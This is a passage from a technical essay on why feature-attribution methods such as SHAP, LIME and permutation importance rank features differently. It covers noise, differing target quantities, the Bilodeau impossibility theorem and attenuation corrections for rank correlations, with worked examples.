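The theorem's stated conditions include collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features, and Caraker and colleagues list zero correlation as one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. But the regression example shows that independent features also swap ranks when the gap is small, so correlation is only one of the things that make conflicting models more common.

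Correlation is not sufficient for instability either. The paper's abstract states that for collinear pairs, ranking "reduces to a coin flip", which is true only if the two features are also about equally important. In the paper's dataset of tumour measurements, worst perimeter and worst area correlate at 0.98 and have similar average attributions (0.940 and 0.901). Their flip rate across 50 models was 48%. Mean area and mean concave points correlate at 0.82 but differ clearly in importance, and their flip rate was 2%. In a set of Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history correlate at 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much, and none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

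The simulations do not show how large the difference in importance needs to be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true coefficients, one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0%.

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. They average the attributions over many trained models and report a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. Averaging $M$ independent runs reduces the noise to $s/\sqrt{M}$, so the average puts the pair in the wrong order with probability $\Phi(-D\sqrt{M}/s)$. Keeping this below 5% takes

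$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{D^2}$$

For the regression with 200 cases, where $D/s$ is 0.5, that means 11 runs. The runs have to differ in whatever causes the noise. Eleven new samples of 200 cases would work, since that amounts to collecting 2,200 cases. Retraining a model eleven times on the same 200 cases would not reduce the sample noise.

For worst perimeter and worst area, the ratio is only about 0.15, and the formula gives roughly 120 models as the number needed. With averages of 25 models, the order of the two features still flipped 29.8% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that the flips disappeared with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models. If they used each model only once, they could compute only one such average and had no second one to compare it with.

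### How well the formula fits

The formula $\Phi(-D/s)$ assumes that the difference is roughly normally distributed. Caraker and colleagues compared its predictions with the observed flip rates of 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six datasets.

| Ratio $D/s$ | Pairs | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 674 | 18.0% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 261 | 22.9% | 22.7% |
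| 1.0 to 1.28 | 99 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3.0 | 115 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Over 3.0 | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The formula's predictions are close when the ratio is above 0.5. Just over half of the pairs fall below that, where the signal is weak, and for these the formula predicts more than twice as many flips as occurred. These pairs flipped less often than those in the next row, although a smaller gap relative to the noise should mean more flips.

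Features that the models hardly use may explain part of the discrepancy. Caraker and colleagues note that many features in a dataset of handwritten digits have almost no importance, so pairs of them have a low gap and a low flip rate. If two features tie at zero in most models, neither ranks first in those models, so they add no flips. A skewed distribution could have a similar effect if one feature ranked slightly higher in nearly every model and much higher in a few, because those few would inflate $s$ without producing any flips.

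Caraker and colleagues call the formula conservative because a warning based on it covers too many pairs rather than too few. That is reasonable for a warning, but the formula would overestimate how much of a disagreement comes from noise. When the ratio is below 0.5, counting the flips across repeated runs is safer.

### What a Z-score of 1.96 means

In practice, a data scientist has to estimate $D$ and $s$ from a limited number of trained models. Caraker and colleagues propose a Z-test for this purpose. With $M$ models, the statistic is

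$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference}|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

They treat a pair as stable when $Z$ reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level, and state that the flip rate is then at most 2.5%, apart from a correction that shrinks as $M$ grows. This rate applies to the average of all $M$ models, but a reader could easily take it to mean that one model in forty will reverse the pair. The flip rate of a single model is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{M})$, as an equation in the same theorem implies. With 25 models and $Z = 1.96$, $D/s = Z/\sqrt{M} = 0.39$, so a single model flips the pair about 35% of the time and two models disagree about 45% of the time.

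| Models in the test | Ratio $D/s$ at $Z$ = 1.96 | Flip rate of one model | $Z$ needed for a one-model flip rate of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 35% | 9.8 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 42% | 19.6 |

Training more models makes the test more sensitive to small gaps, so a pair that barely passes with 100 models is less stable than one that barely passes with five. With enough models, any pair with a nonzero average gap will pass.

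In the tumour data, about 170 of the 435 feature pairs had flip rates above 10%. The Z-test flagged 47 pairs, all correctly, but missed roughly 120 others that a single model orders unreliably. The paper also uses 1.96 as a threshold for the ratio $D/s$ itself, which does identify stable pairs, as all 228 pairs above that value in the calibration had flip rates below 5%.

The relevant figure depends on which ranking people will use. If the bank publishes attributions averaged over 25 models, a $Z$ of 1.96 is reassuring. If it explains its decisions with a single model that it retrains every month, the relevant figure is the 35%.

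### Two methods on one fixed model

In all of these cases, the rankings came from different samples or different trained models. Comparisons of explanation methods usually use the same model for every method. The bank trains one neural network and applies two methods to it, so the chance effects of training and sampling are the same for both.

The two methods use no random sampling, so each is a fixed function of the trained network $f$, and we can write their outputs as $a(f)$ and $b(f)$. If both compute the same target quantity correctly, $a(f) = b(f)$ for every network, however erratic the training. If retraining with another seed put debt above salary in one ranking, it would do the same in the other, and their correlation would stay at 1. Training noise and sample noise can make both rankings unreliable as descriptions of what drives repayment, but they can't make the rankings differ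 from each other.

Explainer noise can lower agreement between methods, because each method draws its own random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this noise by running each method 50 times on each of 50 cases, with the model held fixed, and checking how much two features' score distributions overlapped. If the scores are normally distributed with equal noise, the overlap, like the flip rate, depends only on the ratio of the gap between the mean scores to the noise. In synthetic data, fitting more features into the same range of importance shortened the reliable part of the ranking, and the same crowding made the gene lists unstable.

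On a random forest, SHAP gave nearly identical scores in every run on two of the four datasets. On the other two, its scores overlapped somewhat, and LIME generally had a shorter reliable ranking than SHAP. Whether explainer noise matters therefore depends on the method and the data, and a data scientist can check this by rerunning the method on the same model.

Weak signal can therefore explain at most part of the disagreement in earlier studies. The average tau between methods on DistilBERT was only 0.11, but sample noise can't have caused this because the methods explained the same trained model. The figure matches the expected tau between two samples of 200 cases in the five-feature example only by coincidence. On the COMPAS data, Krishna and colleagues had also removed most of the explainer noise, and the methods still disagreed.

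Weak signal can also contribute to disagreement on a fixed model by leaving attributions so close together that a small difference between two target quantities reverses their order. For example, a fitted regression might have two independent features, again with standard deviation 1, whose weights are 0.080 and 0.077. The first follows a normal distribution and the second a uniform one. The average absolute SHAP value is the weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from its mean, which is 0.798 for the normal feature and 0.866 for the uniform one. Permutation importance, measured by squared error on the training data and averaged over many shuffles, is twice the square of the weight.

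| Weights | Average absolute SHAP value | Permutation importance | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.080 and 0.077 | 0.064 and 0.067 | 0.0128 and 0.0119 | Opposite |
| 0.100 and 0.050 | 0.080 and 0.043 | 0.0200 and 0.0050 | Same |

Both methods are correct in both rows. When the gap between the weights is wide, the data scientist's choice of method makes no difference. When the weights are nearly equal, SHAP ranks the uniform feature first and permutation importance ranks the normal one first. More runs or shuffles would not make them agree, because noise doesn't cause the reversal.

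## The view that the methods measure different things

Two correct methods can rank features differently even with unlimited data and no noise, if they have different target quantities. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, give a small example from brain imaging. Researchers want to predict a person's fluid intelligence, $y$, from the strength of two connections between brain regions. People move their heads in the scanner, which distorts the measurements. Suppose the first measurement equals $y$ minus head motion $m$, and the second is nothing but head motion:

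$$FC_1 = y - m, \qquad FC_2 = m$$

A linear model that adds the two measurements predicts $y$ perfectly, because the motion cancels out. Both features have a weight of 1, so treating the weights as attributions would make the features look equally important. The Haufe transform instead scores each feature by its covariance with the model's prediction. If motion is unrelated to intelligence and $y$ has a variance of 1, $FC_1$ scores 1 and $FC_2$ scores 0.

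Each answer is right for a different purpose. If a technician overwrites $FC_2$ in the data file and leaves $FC_1$ alone, the prediction changes by the full amount of the edit, as the weight of 1 implies. But $FC_2$ on its own carries no information about intelligence, so a neuroscientist looking for connections related to intelligence should ignore it, as the covariance of 0 implies. If the person's head moves instead, both measurements change and the changes cancel, so the prediction stays the same, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization*.

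### Features that cancel noise

Statisticians call a feature like $FC_2$ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

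*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that common methods assign in a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. When the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, LIME, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the Haufe transform gives it zero. At one plotted setting, with a noise correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is about 1% larger than the informative feature's, and at other settings it can be more than twice as large.

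Adding a third measurement to the brain example changes the ranking. Let intelligence be the sum of two independent parts, $a$ with variance 1 and $b$ with variance 0.25, and let the measurements be $a - m$, $m$ and $b$, where $m$ also has variance 1. The perfect model still adds the measurements together. If everything is normally distributed, the average absolute SHAP values are 1.13, 0.80 and 0.40, but the covariances with the prediction are 1, 0 and 0.25. SHAP therefore ranks $m$, which is pure head motion, above $b$, a real component of intelligence, while the Haufe transform ranks $b$ above $m$. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.5.

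### The choices that define a target quantity

A method's name doesn't fully specify what the method measures. Several other choices, made by the user or set by the software's defaults, can each change the ranking.

The baseline is the input with which a method compares the actual one. For the loan model, the bank could use the average applicant or a typical approved applicant:

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Rank | Approved applicant | Attribution | Rank |
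|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary (thousands) | 65 | 50 | +6.0 | 1 | 62 | +1.2 | 4 |
| Credit score (points) | 630 | 680 | −5.0 | 2 | 690 | −6.0 | 2 |
| Debt (thousands) | 20 | 12 | −4.0 | 3 | 6 | −7.0 | 1 |
| Years in job | 11 | 6 | +3.0 | 4 | 8 | +1.8 | 3 |
| Loan size (thousands) | 12 | 16 | +1.0 | 5 | 15 | +0.75 | 5 |

These two rankings had a correlation of 0.3 in the bank's puzzle, but here one exact rule produced both from the same model. Salary contributes most to the applicant's difference from the average, and debt contributes most to the difference from a typical approved applicant. Someone the bank has refused would probably want the second explanation.

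In image analysis, users often choose a single colour as the baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 benchmark on detecting floods in radar images, warns that an important region can get a low score if it already matches the baseline, because replacing it barely changes the image.

Methods also differ in how they fill in absent features. Interventional SHAP draws their values without regard to the features that are present, whereas conditional SHAP draws values that are plausible given those features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns the first of two correlated features and ignores the second. Interventional SHAP gives the ignored feature a score of zero, but conditional SHAP gives it a nonzero score.

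A small extension of this example reverses a ranking. Suppose a bank's model gives 1 point for a high salary and 0.2 points for long employment, and does not use whether the applicant lives in an expensive district. Each characteristic is present in half of all applicants. Salary and district are both high or both low for 90% of applicants, and employment is independent of both. For an applicant with all three characteristics, the interventional scores are 0.5 for salary, 0.1 for employment and 0 for district. The conditional scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so district ranks above employment even though the model uses only employment of the two.

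*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* treats such conditional scores as misleading. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that which version is right depends on the application. An auditor checking which inputs affect the bank's decisions needs the interventional scores, while the conditional scores suit a researcher studying which characteristics carry information about the score. Tree SHAP can calculate either version, so two analysts may get different rankings from the same software.

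Three further choices can also reverse a ranking:

- Sign or absolute value. Ranking the loan applicant's attributions from most positive to most negative, instead of by size, puts credit score last instead of second. The two rankings of the same five numbers have a correlation of 0.1.
- The model output. Suppose a classifier sorts articles into hockey and baseball. The word "team" adds 2 to the raw scores of both topics, and "puck" adds 1 to the hockey score only. "Team" contributes more to the raw hockey score, but it contributes nothing to the probability of hockey, which depends only on the difference between the scores.
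- Prediction or loss. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + 0.5x_3$, but the model predicts $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3$, where the features are independent and normal with variance 1. SHAP ranks $x_2$ above $x_3$ because it moves the prediction more. Permutation importance with squared error gives $x_2$ zero and $x_3$ 0.5, because shuffling a useless feature doesn't make the model any worse on average.

Methods also differ in how they divide the effect of an interaction, which occurs when one feature's effect depends on another. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the model $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, in which $X_1$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. $X_4$ is normal with mean $X_3$ and variance 1. A method can score a feature by its effect when it is the only one known, by its effect when it is the last to become known, or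 by the Shapley average over all orders. With interventional filling, the average absolute scores are:

| Feature | Known alone | Shapley value | Known last |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| $X_3$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_4$ | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ tie for last place in the first column and for first place in the last column. The Spearman correlation between those columns is −0.78, although every number is exact.

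### When disagreement is informative

In their 2026 survey of local additive attribution, Sarpong and Commey classify methods by five such choices: how to represent absent features, what reference to use, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which perturbations to apply, and how to pass credit back through a network's layers. They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices. Otherwise, they write, it "reflects the choices, not the model."

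They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same model output and use the same units as features, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare how they fill in absent features and which baselines they use.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks find no mismatch.

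This order is sensible because the first two steps require only reading the documentation and settings. The conflicts Krishna and colleagues found between the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP would fail the second step because the plain gradient has no baseline.

The principle itself is too strong. In the GRANITE example, the scores for $X_1$ on a single case are 0 when it is the only feature known and $3x_1x_2$ when it is the last to become known. The difference is the model's interaction term, so the disagreement carries information about the model. Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that when two methods fill in absent features the same way and differ only in how they treat interactions, interactions account for the whole difference between their scores. They also show that when two methods differ only in whether they use interventional or conditional filling, the difference comes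 from dependence between features.

These results suggest a practical check: split the data into regions where the interactions or dependencies are weak, as Herbinger and colleagues do, and see whether the disagreement disappears. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, the effect of $X_1$ is $3x_1$ whether $X_1$ is known alone or last, so the methods agree. Disagreement caused by random error would not disappear in this way. The check doesn't detect every mismatch, because the loan model has no interactions and its features are independent, yet changing the baseline still reordered the features.

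### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

A method can measure its target quantity correctly and still be useless for the user's purpose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result of this kind for methods with two properties, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline.
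- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little, for example whether a somewhat higher salary would raise or lower the applicant's score. The user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant. Let sensitivity and specificity be the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that have it. The theorem states that

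$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin already achieves equality, so the attributions guarantee no improvement over guessing.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around the applicant and the baseline to include values outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours under consideration inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

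A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the score depends only on salary, the applicant scores 61, and the average score is 55. Completeness forces salary's attribution to be +6. Another model could give the same applicant score and the same average, so its attribution would also be +6. Yet near the applicant's salary of 65 thousand, one model's score might rise with salary while the other's falls. The +6 correctly describes the applicant's difference from the average, but it does not show whether a pay rise would increase the score.

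The worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of one-feature polynomials, they prove that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and compared the attributions with how the outputs changed when they varied one feature directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to increase or decrease a feature and at detecting features the model was insensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then, where possible, query the model directly, for example by changing the salary and recording the new score.

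The theorem concerns what a user can infer from one method's attributions. It doesn't show that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as evidence for this. Two complete and linear methods can agree perfectly, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do on the loan model when both use the average applicant as the baseline.

### Shapley values for molecules

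It is harder to tell whether target quantities differ when all the methods claim to compute Shapley values. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, trained models to predict whether a chemical compound is active against each of ten proteins. The input was a list of 2,048 yes-or-no features that describe the compound's structure, and the predictions were nearly perfect. For each type of model, they compared Kernel SHAP with a calculation designed for that type:

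| Model | Model-specific method | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Tree SHAP | Yes, assuming independent features |
| Neural network | Deep-SHAP | No |
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | SVERAD | Yes |
| Support vector machine, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA | Yes |

Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP agreed closely only on the random forest, where their Pearson correlation was 0.97. Kernel SHAP attributed 90% of the total importance to fewer than 20% of the features, whereas SVERAD and SVETA spread that 90% across about 60% of them.

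Lamens and Bajorath suspect that random sampling and incomplete convergence contributed to the differences, which is plausible with 2,048 features. But Kernel SHAP's scores for the two support vector machines correlated at 0.94, which would be surprising if they were mostly independent sampling noise. Reusing the same random subsets for both models could produce such a correlation, as could a systematic error. The methods may also have explained different outputs, because SVERAD and SVETA explain the prediction on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds) and Kernel SHAP may not have. The study doesn't separate these causes.

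Its feature-removal test gave similar results for Kernel SHAP and the model-specific methods. Lamens and Bajorath ranked the features by total importance over all test compounds, removed the least important in stages, and retrained the models each time. Accuracy remained stable until only about 50 features were left, while removing features at random reduced it much sooner. Lamens and Bajorath take this as evidence that all the methods found the features that determine the predictions. A more cautious reading is that each ranking put enough informative features near the top. As with the breast-cancer genes, different sets of features can predict equally well, so two conflicting rankings can both pass this test.

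### Whether this view can excuse any method

If methods can disagree because they measure different quantities, a developer could defend almost any method by claiming that it measures something else. Haufe and colleagues similarly complain that developers often define a method only by its algorithm, so that "the method defines the problem it solves" and its results cannot be wrong. Their example is LIME, whose inventors never specified which features a correct explanation should highlight.

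Their remedy is to state the problem first, derive a criterion for a correct answer, and test the method on data where the answer is known. One such criterion is the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive a nonzero attribution only if it is statistically related to the outcome. The motion example is a simple test of this property, which the Haufe transform passes and the regression weights fail.

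The test is fair only if the developer claims that the method finds features related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues consider this property necessary for most practical uses of attributions, including checks on which features a model uses. They point out that a high score for a protected characteristic such as age may only mean that the model is removing age-related variation from another feature. Whether that matters depends on the rule the auditor has to enforce. If the law forbids any use of age, a model that uses it to correct another feature breaks the law, and an auditor could miss the violation if the method gave age a score of zero.

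Stating a method's target quantity therefore makes the method testable, but not necessarily useful. For several families of methods, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the question people usually want answered, the quantity the method estimates, and the gap between them. The bank can use the same approach. If a developer claims that a method gives zero to inputs the model ignores, the bank can add a column that the model never reads but that correlates with salary. Interventional SHAP should give this column zero, and a nonzero score that persists after averaging many runs would show that the program is faulty.

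## What a Spearman correlation between two rankings can show

Noise lowers the correlation between two rankings, so the bank could get 0.3 even if the quantities its two methods are meant to measure agree closely. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904, in the same paper as his rank coefficient. A data scientist who knows how noisy each method is can use his formula to estimate what the correlation would be without the noise. The formula assumes that the two methods' errors are independent, which is often false when both explain the same trained model.

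### Attenuation and reliability

Suppose method A gives each feature the score $x = a + e$, where $a$ is the target quantity and $e$ is noise, and method B gives it $y = b + h$ in the same way. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. If the noise averages to zero and is unrelated to the target quantities and to the other method's noise, it doesn't change the covariance on average, because positive and negative errors cancel. But it does increase the variance of each set of scores. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, which gives

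$$r_{xy} = r_{ab}\sqrt{R_A R_B}, \qquad R_A = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between the two target quantities, and $R_A$ is method A's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores across features that isn't noise. If the target quantities correlate at 0.9 and each method has a reliability of 0.3, the scores will correlate at only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Statisticians call this reduction attenuation.

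Weak signal lowers reliability because the true attributions differ little compared with the noise. In the earlier regression with five coefficients between 0.50 and 0.58, the variance of the coefficients is 0.001 and that of the noise is $1/n$. Reliability is therefore 0.17 with 200 cases, 0.67 with 2,000 and 0.95 with 20,000. Doubling the spread of the coefficients would raise reliability as much as quadrupling the number of cases.

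Adding features doesn't help in the same way. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, derives the formula and notes that a mere increase in the number of observations does not remove the attenuation. In a feature ranking, the observations are the features, so a text of 500 words suffers as much attenuation as one of 50 if the reliabilities are equal. Averaging several runs of each method does help. It divides the noise variance by the number of runs $k$, which raises the reliability from $R$ to

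$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging ten runs would raise a reliability of 0.3 to 0.81.

Rerunning a method shows how large its noise is, which can't be observed directly. Two independent runs of method A have the same target quantity and the same reliability, so by the attenuation formula their correlation is exactly $R_A$. *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues* (2015) uses this approach in biology. The measured levels of proteins and of the RNA that encodes them had a correlation of only 0.29 across tissues. After correction for noise, RNA explained about half of the variance in protein levels, which implies a correlation of about 0.7. According to the paper, this estimate is uncertain, partly because the reliabilities were low.

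The factor $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$ is the noise ceiling, the correlation we would expect between two noisy methods if their target quantities agreed perfectly. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives the disattenuated correlation. If both of the bank's methods had a reliability of 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.4, and the observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a disattenuated correlation of 0.75.

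Some researchers use "noise ceiling" to mean the square root of a single reliability. This square root is the correlation between noisy scores and their own noise-free values. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, calculate it for people's ratings of how authentic images look. When they compare the ratings with a neural network's predictions, which also vary between training runs, they include the network's reliability too. If one method has a reliability of 0.3, the ceiling on its correlation with another method is 0.55 if the other method is exact and 0.30 if it is equally noisy.

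Reliability measures only how consistently a method gives the same result when it is rerun, so a program that computes the wrong quantity with no random error has a reliability of 1. The disattenuated correlation therefore estimates how well the two methods' target quantities agree, but it can't show whether either is the quantity the user wanted.

### From scores to ranks

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations between scores but only approximate for Spearman correlations. If the scores are normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to a Spearman correlation of

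$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}$$

The 0.9 in the example above becomes 0.89 and the 0.27 becomes 0.26, so the change to ranks makes little difference.

Statisticians know much less when the data are not normal. Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler (2018), in *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations*, looked for conditions under which independent errors must pull a rank correlation towards zero. They found fairly simple ones for Kendall's tau but none for Spearman's coefficient. They also simulated normal data with a true correlation of 0.5 and error variance half as large as the true variance. The observed Spearman correlation was about one third too low, and the attenuation formula predicts the same reduction, from 0.48 to 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by the Spearman correlation between repeated measurements, 0.65, gives 0.49, which is within 0.01 of the true Spearman correlation of 0.48.

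Kitagawa and colleagues also developed a correction that doesn't require normal data. It reduced the mean squared error by 50% to 85% in samples of 1,000, but few tabular models have close to that many features. *Interval estimation for rank correlation coefficients based on the probit transformation* (Rosner and Glynn, 2007) provides confidence intervals for rank correlations and extends them to data with measurement error.

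*Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026), which compares audio models with recordings of brain activity, instead assumes that the noise is added to the ranks themselves, so the original formula applies directly. This assumption can't be exactly true, because the top feature can only fall and the bottom one can only rise, so the error in a rank depends on the true rank.

The approximation is most likely to mislead when a few features matter and most do not. Suppose a text has 100 words, of which ten have large and clearly different attributions and 90 have a true attribution of zero. Two runs of the same method will put the ten words in the same order and the other 90 in random order. The expected Spearman correlation between the runs is

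$$1-\frac{90\,(90^2-1)}{100\,(100^2-1)} = 0.27$$

The Pearson correlation between the same two runs would be close to 1, because the large attributions dominate it. If two methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.27 on this text, dividing it by a Pearson reliability near 1 would leave it near 0.27 and suggest a serious disagreement. Dividing it by the Spearman reliability, which is also 0.27, would give 1 and correctly suggest no disagreement. The data scientist should therefore use the same coefficient for the reliabilities as for the correlation they correct.

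### Errors that two methods share

When the bank applies two methods to the same trained network, both sets of scores contain the same accidents of training. Their errors are then correlated, and the attenuation formula needs another term. If $r_e$ is the correlation between the errors,

$$r_{xy} = r_{ab}\sqrt{R_A R_B} + r_e\sqrt{(1-R_A)(1-R_B)}$$

Shared errors can raise the observed correlation far above the supposed ceiling. If the target quantities correlate at 0.9, both reliabilities are 0.3, and the errors correlate at 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.83. Dividing 0.83 by the ceiling of 0.3 gives an impossible "corrected" correlation of 2.8.

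*Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a machine-learning case in which the errors in two scores for individual training examples correlated at 0.28 when both scores came from the same training run. The paper recommends taking each score from a different run when calculating the observed correlation, so that the errors are independent. *Identification of relevant performance indicators in round-robin tournaments* (2020) uses the same idea for football leagues in which each team plays every other team twice. It splits the matches into two sets and correlates one performance indicator from one set with a second indicator from the other.

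For the bank, this means training the network twice and comparing method A on one fit with method B on the other. The results might look like this:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Method A on fit 1, method A on fit 2 | 0.50 |
| Method B on fit 1, method B on fit 2 | 0.50 |
| Method A and method B on the same fit | 0.75 |
| Method A on one fit, method B on the other | 0.40 |

Dividing the same-fit correlation by the noise ceiling of 0.50 gives 1.5, which is too high to be a correlation. Dividing the crossed correlation by the same ceiling gives 0.8, a plausible estimate of how well the two target quantities agree on average across training runs.

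Two fits with different random seeds have independent training noise, but they share sample noise if the bank trained both on the same customers. To make the sample noise independent as well, the bank would have to train them on separate groups of customers. It could split the existing data in half, but the result would then describe models trained on half as much data.

The crossed comparison shows whether the methods agree about what such networks typically rely on. An auditor would want to check whether the methods agree about the network in use. For that, the data scientist should include only explainer noise in the reliabilities, and measure it by rerunning each method on that network with separate random draws.

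Confusing these two situations can hide a real disagreement. Suppose two exact methods have a correlation of 0.3 with each other on the bank's network, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with itself after retraining. Neither method has any explainer noise, and both were applied to the same network, so the ceiling is 1 and the corrected correlation is still 0.3. Dividing by the retraining correlation instead would give 1, wrongly attributing all of the disagreement to noise.

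### An example with attention heads

*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) estimates a noise ceiling for rankings of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. The same arithmetic applies to rankings of input features.

For each head, they measured how closely its output at a word aligned with the vector it computes from that word alone. They also measured how much the model's error in predicting text changed when they removed the aligned part of the output. If alignment shows which heads can lose that part without harm, the rankings of heads by these two measures should be related.

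In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the Spearman correlation between the heads' alignment scores and the effects of removing them was only 0.149 across 144 heads. To estimate how much noise contributed to this low value, Basavaraj and Kumar split their documents into two halves and repeated the measurements on each. The alignment scores barely changed, with a reliability of 0.994, but the removal effects had a reliability of only 0.419. With this much noise, even a perfect underlying correlation would be measured as about $\sqrt{0.419 \times 0.994}$ = 0.645, so the adjusted correlation is 0.149/0.645 = 0.231.

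This correction is too large because the raw correlation comes from scores averaged over both halves, while the reliabilities come from single halves, which are noisier. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which measures how irrelevant text changes language models' answers, uses the Spearman–Brown formula for the same problem. With $k=2$, the formula raises the reliabilities for Pythia-160M to 0.591 and 0.997. The ceiling becomes 0.77 and the adjusted correlation becomes 0.19.

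| Model | Raw correlation | Ceiling from half samples | Adjusted correlation | Ceiling with Spearman–Brown | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.462 | 0.890 | 0.519 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.149 | 0.645 | 0.231 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-410M | −0.025 | 0.726 | −0.034 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.187 | 0.809 | 0.232 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.003 | 0.782 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

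Basavaraj and Kumar acknowledge the mismatch and call their adjusted values diagnostics rather than estimates of the true correlation. The mismatch doesn't undermine their broader conclusion that noise can't be the main reason the two rankings are nearly unrelated in the Pythia models. The ceilings are high enough for a strong relationship to show. *The Illusion of Robustness* reaches a similar conclusion about its own data. Its scores had reliabilities of at least 0.75 on one benchmark, yet the correlations between different models were near zero.

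### What the correction can't do

A corrected correlation is no more certain than the original, because dividing by the ceiling increases the estimate and its uncertainty in the same proportion. If the two rankings for Pythia-160M were unrelated, chance would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the raw 0.149 is 1.8 standard deviations from zero, and so is the corrected value. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warnings that corrected values are unsuitable for significance tests and cannot replace precise measurement.

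The reliabilities are estimates too, and when one of them is close to zero, a small error in it can greatly change the corrected correlation. One example in *Measured or Real?* compares two scores within each of 100 image classes, and the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in 70 of them. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) provides a method and software for calculating confidence sets for corrected correlations. Schumacker would report a value above 1 as 1.0, but a reader would take that for perfect agreement when it may only reflect a poor reliability estimate or errors shared by the methods.

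Taking absolute values creates a subtler problem, because the noise no longer averages to zero. If a feature has a true attribution of zero and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, its absolute score averages about $0.8\sigma$. When some features are noisier than others, an irrelevant but noisy feature can consistently rank above one with a small, precisely measured attribution. This ranking would look reliable across reruns. Averaging the signed scores over runs before taking absolute values largely avoids the problem.

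### Few features, ties and averages

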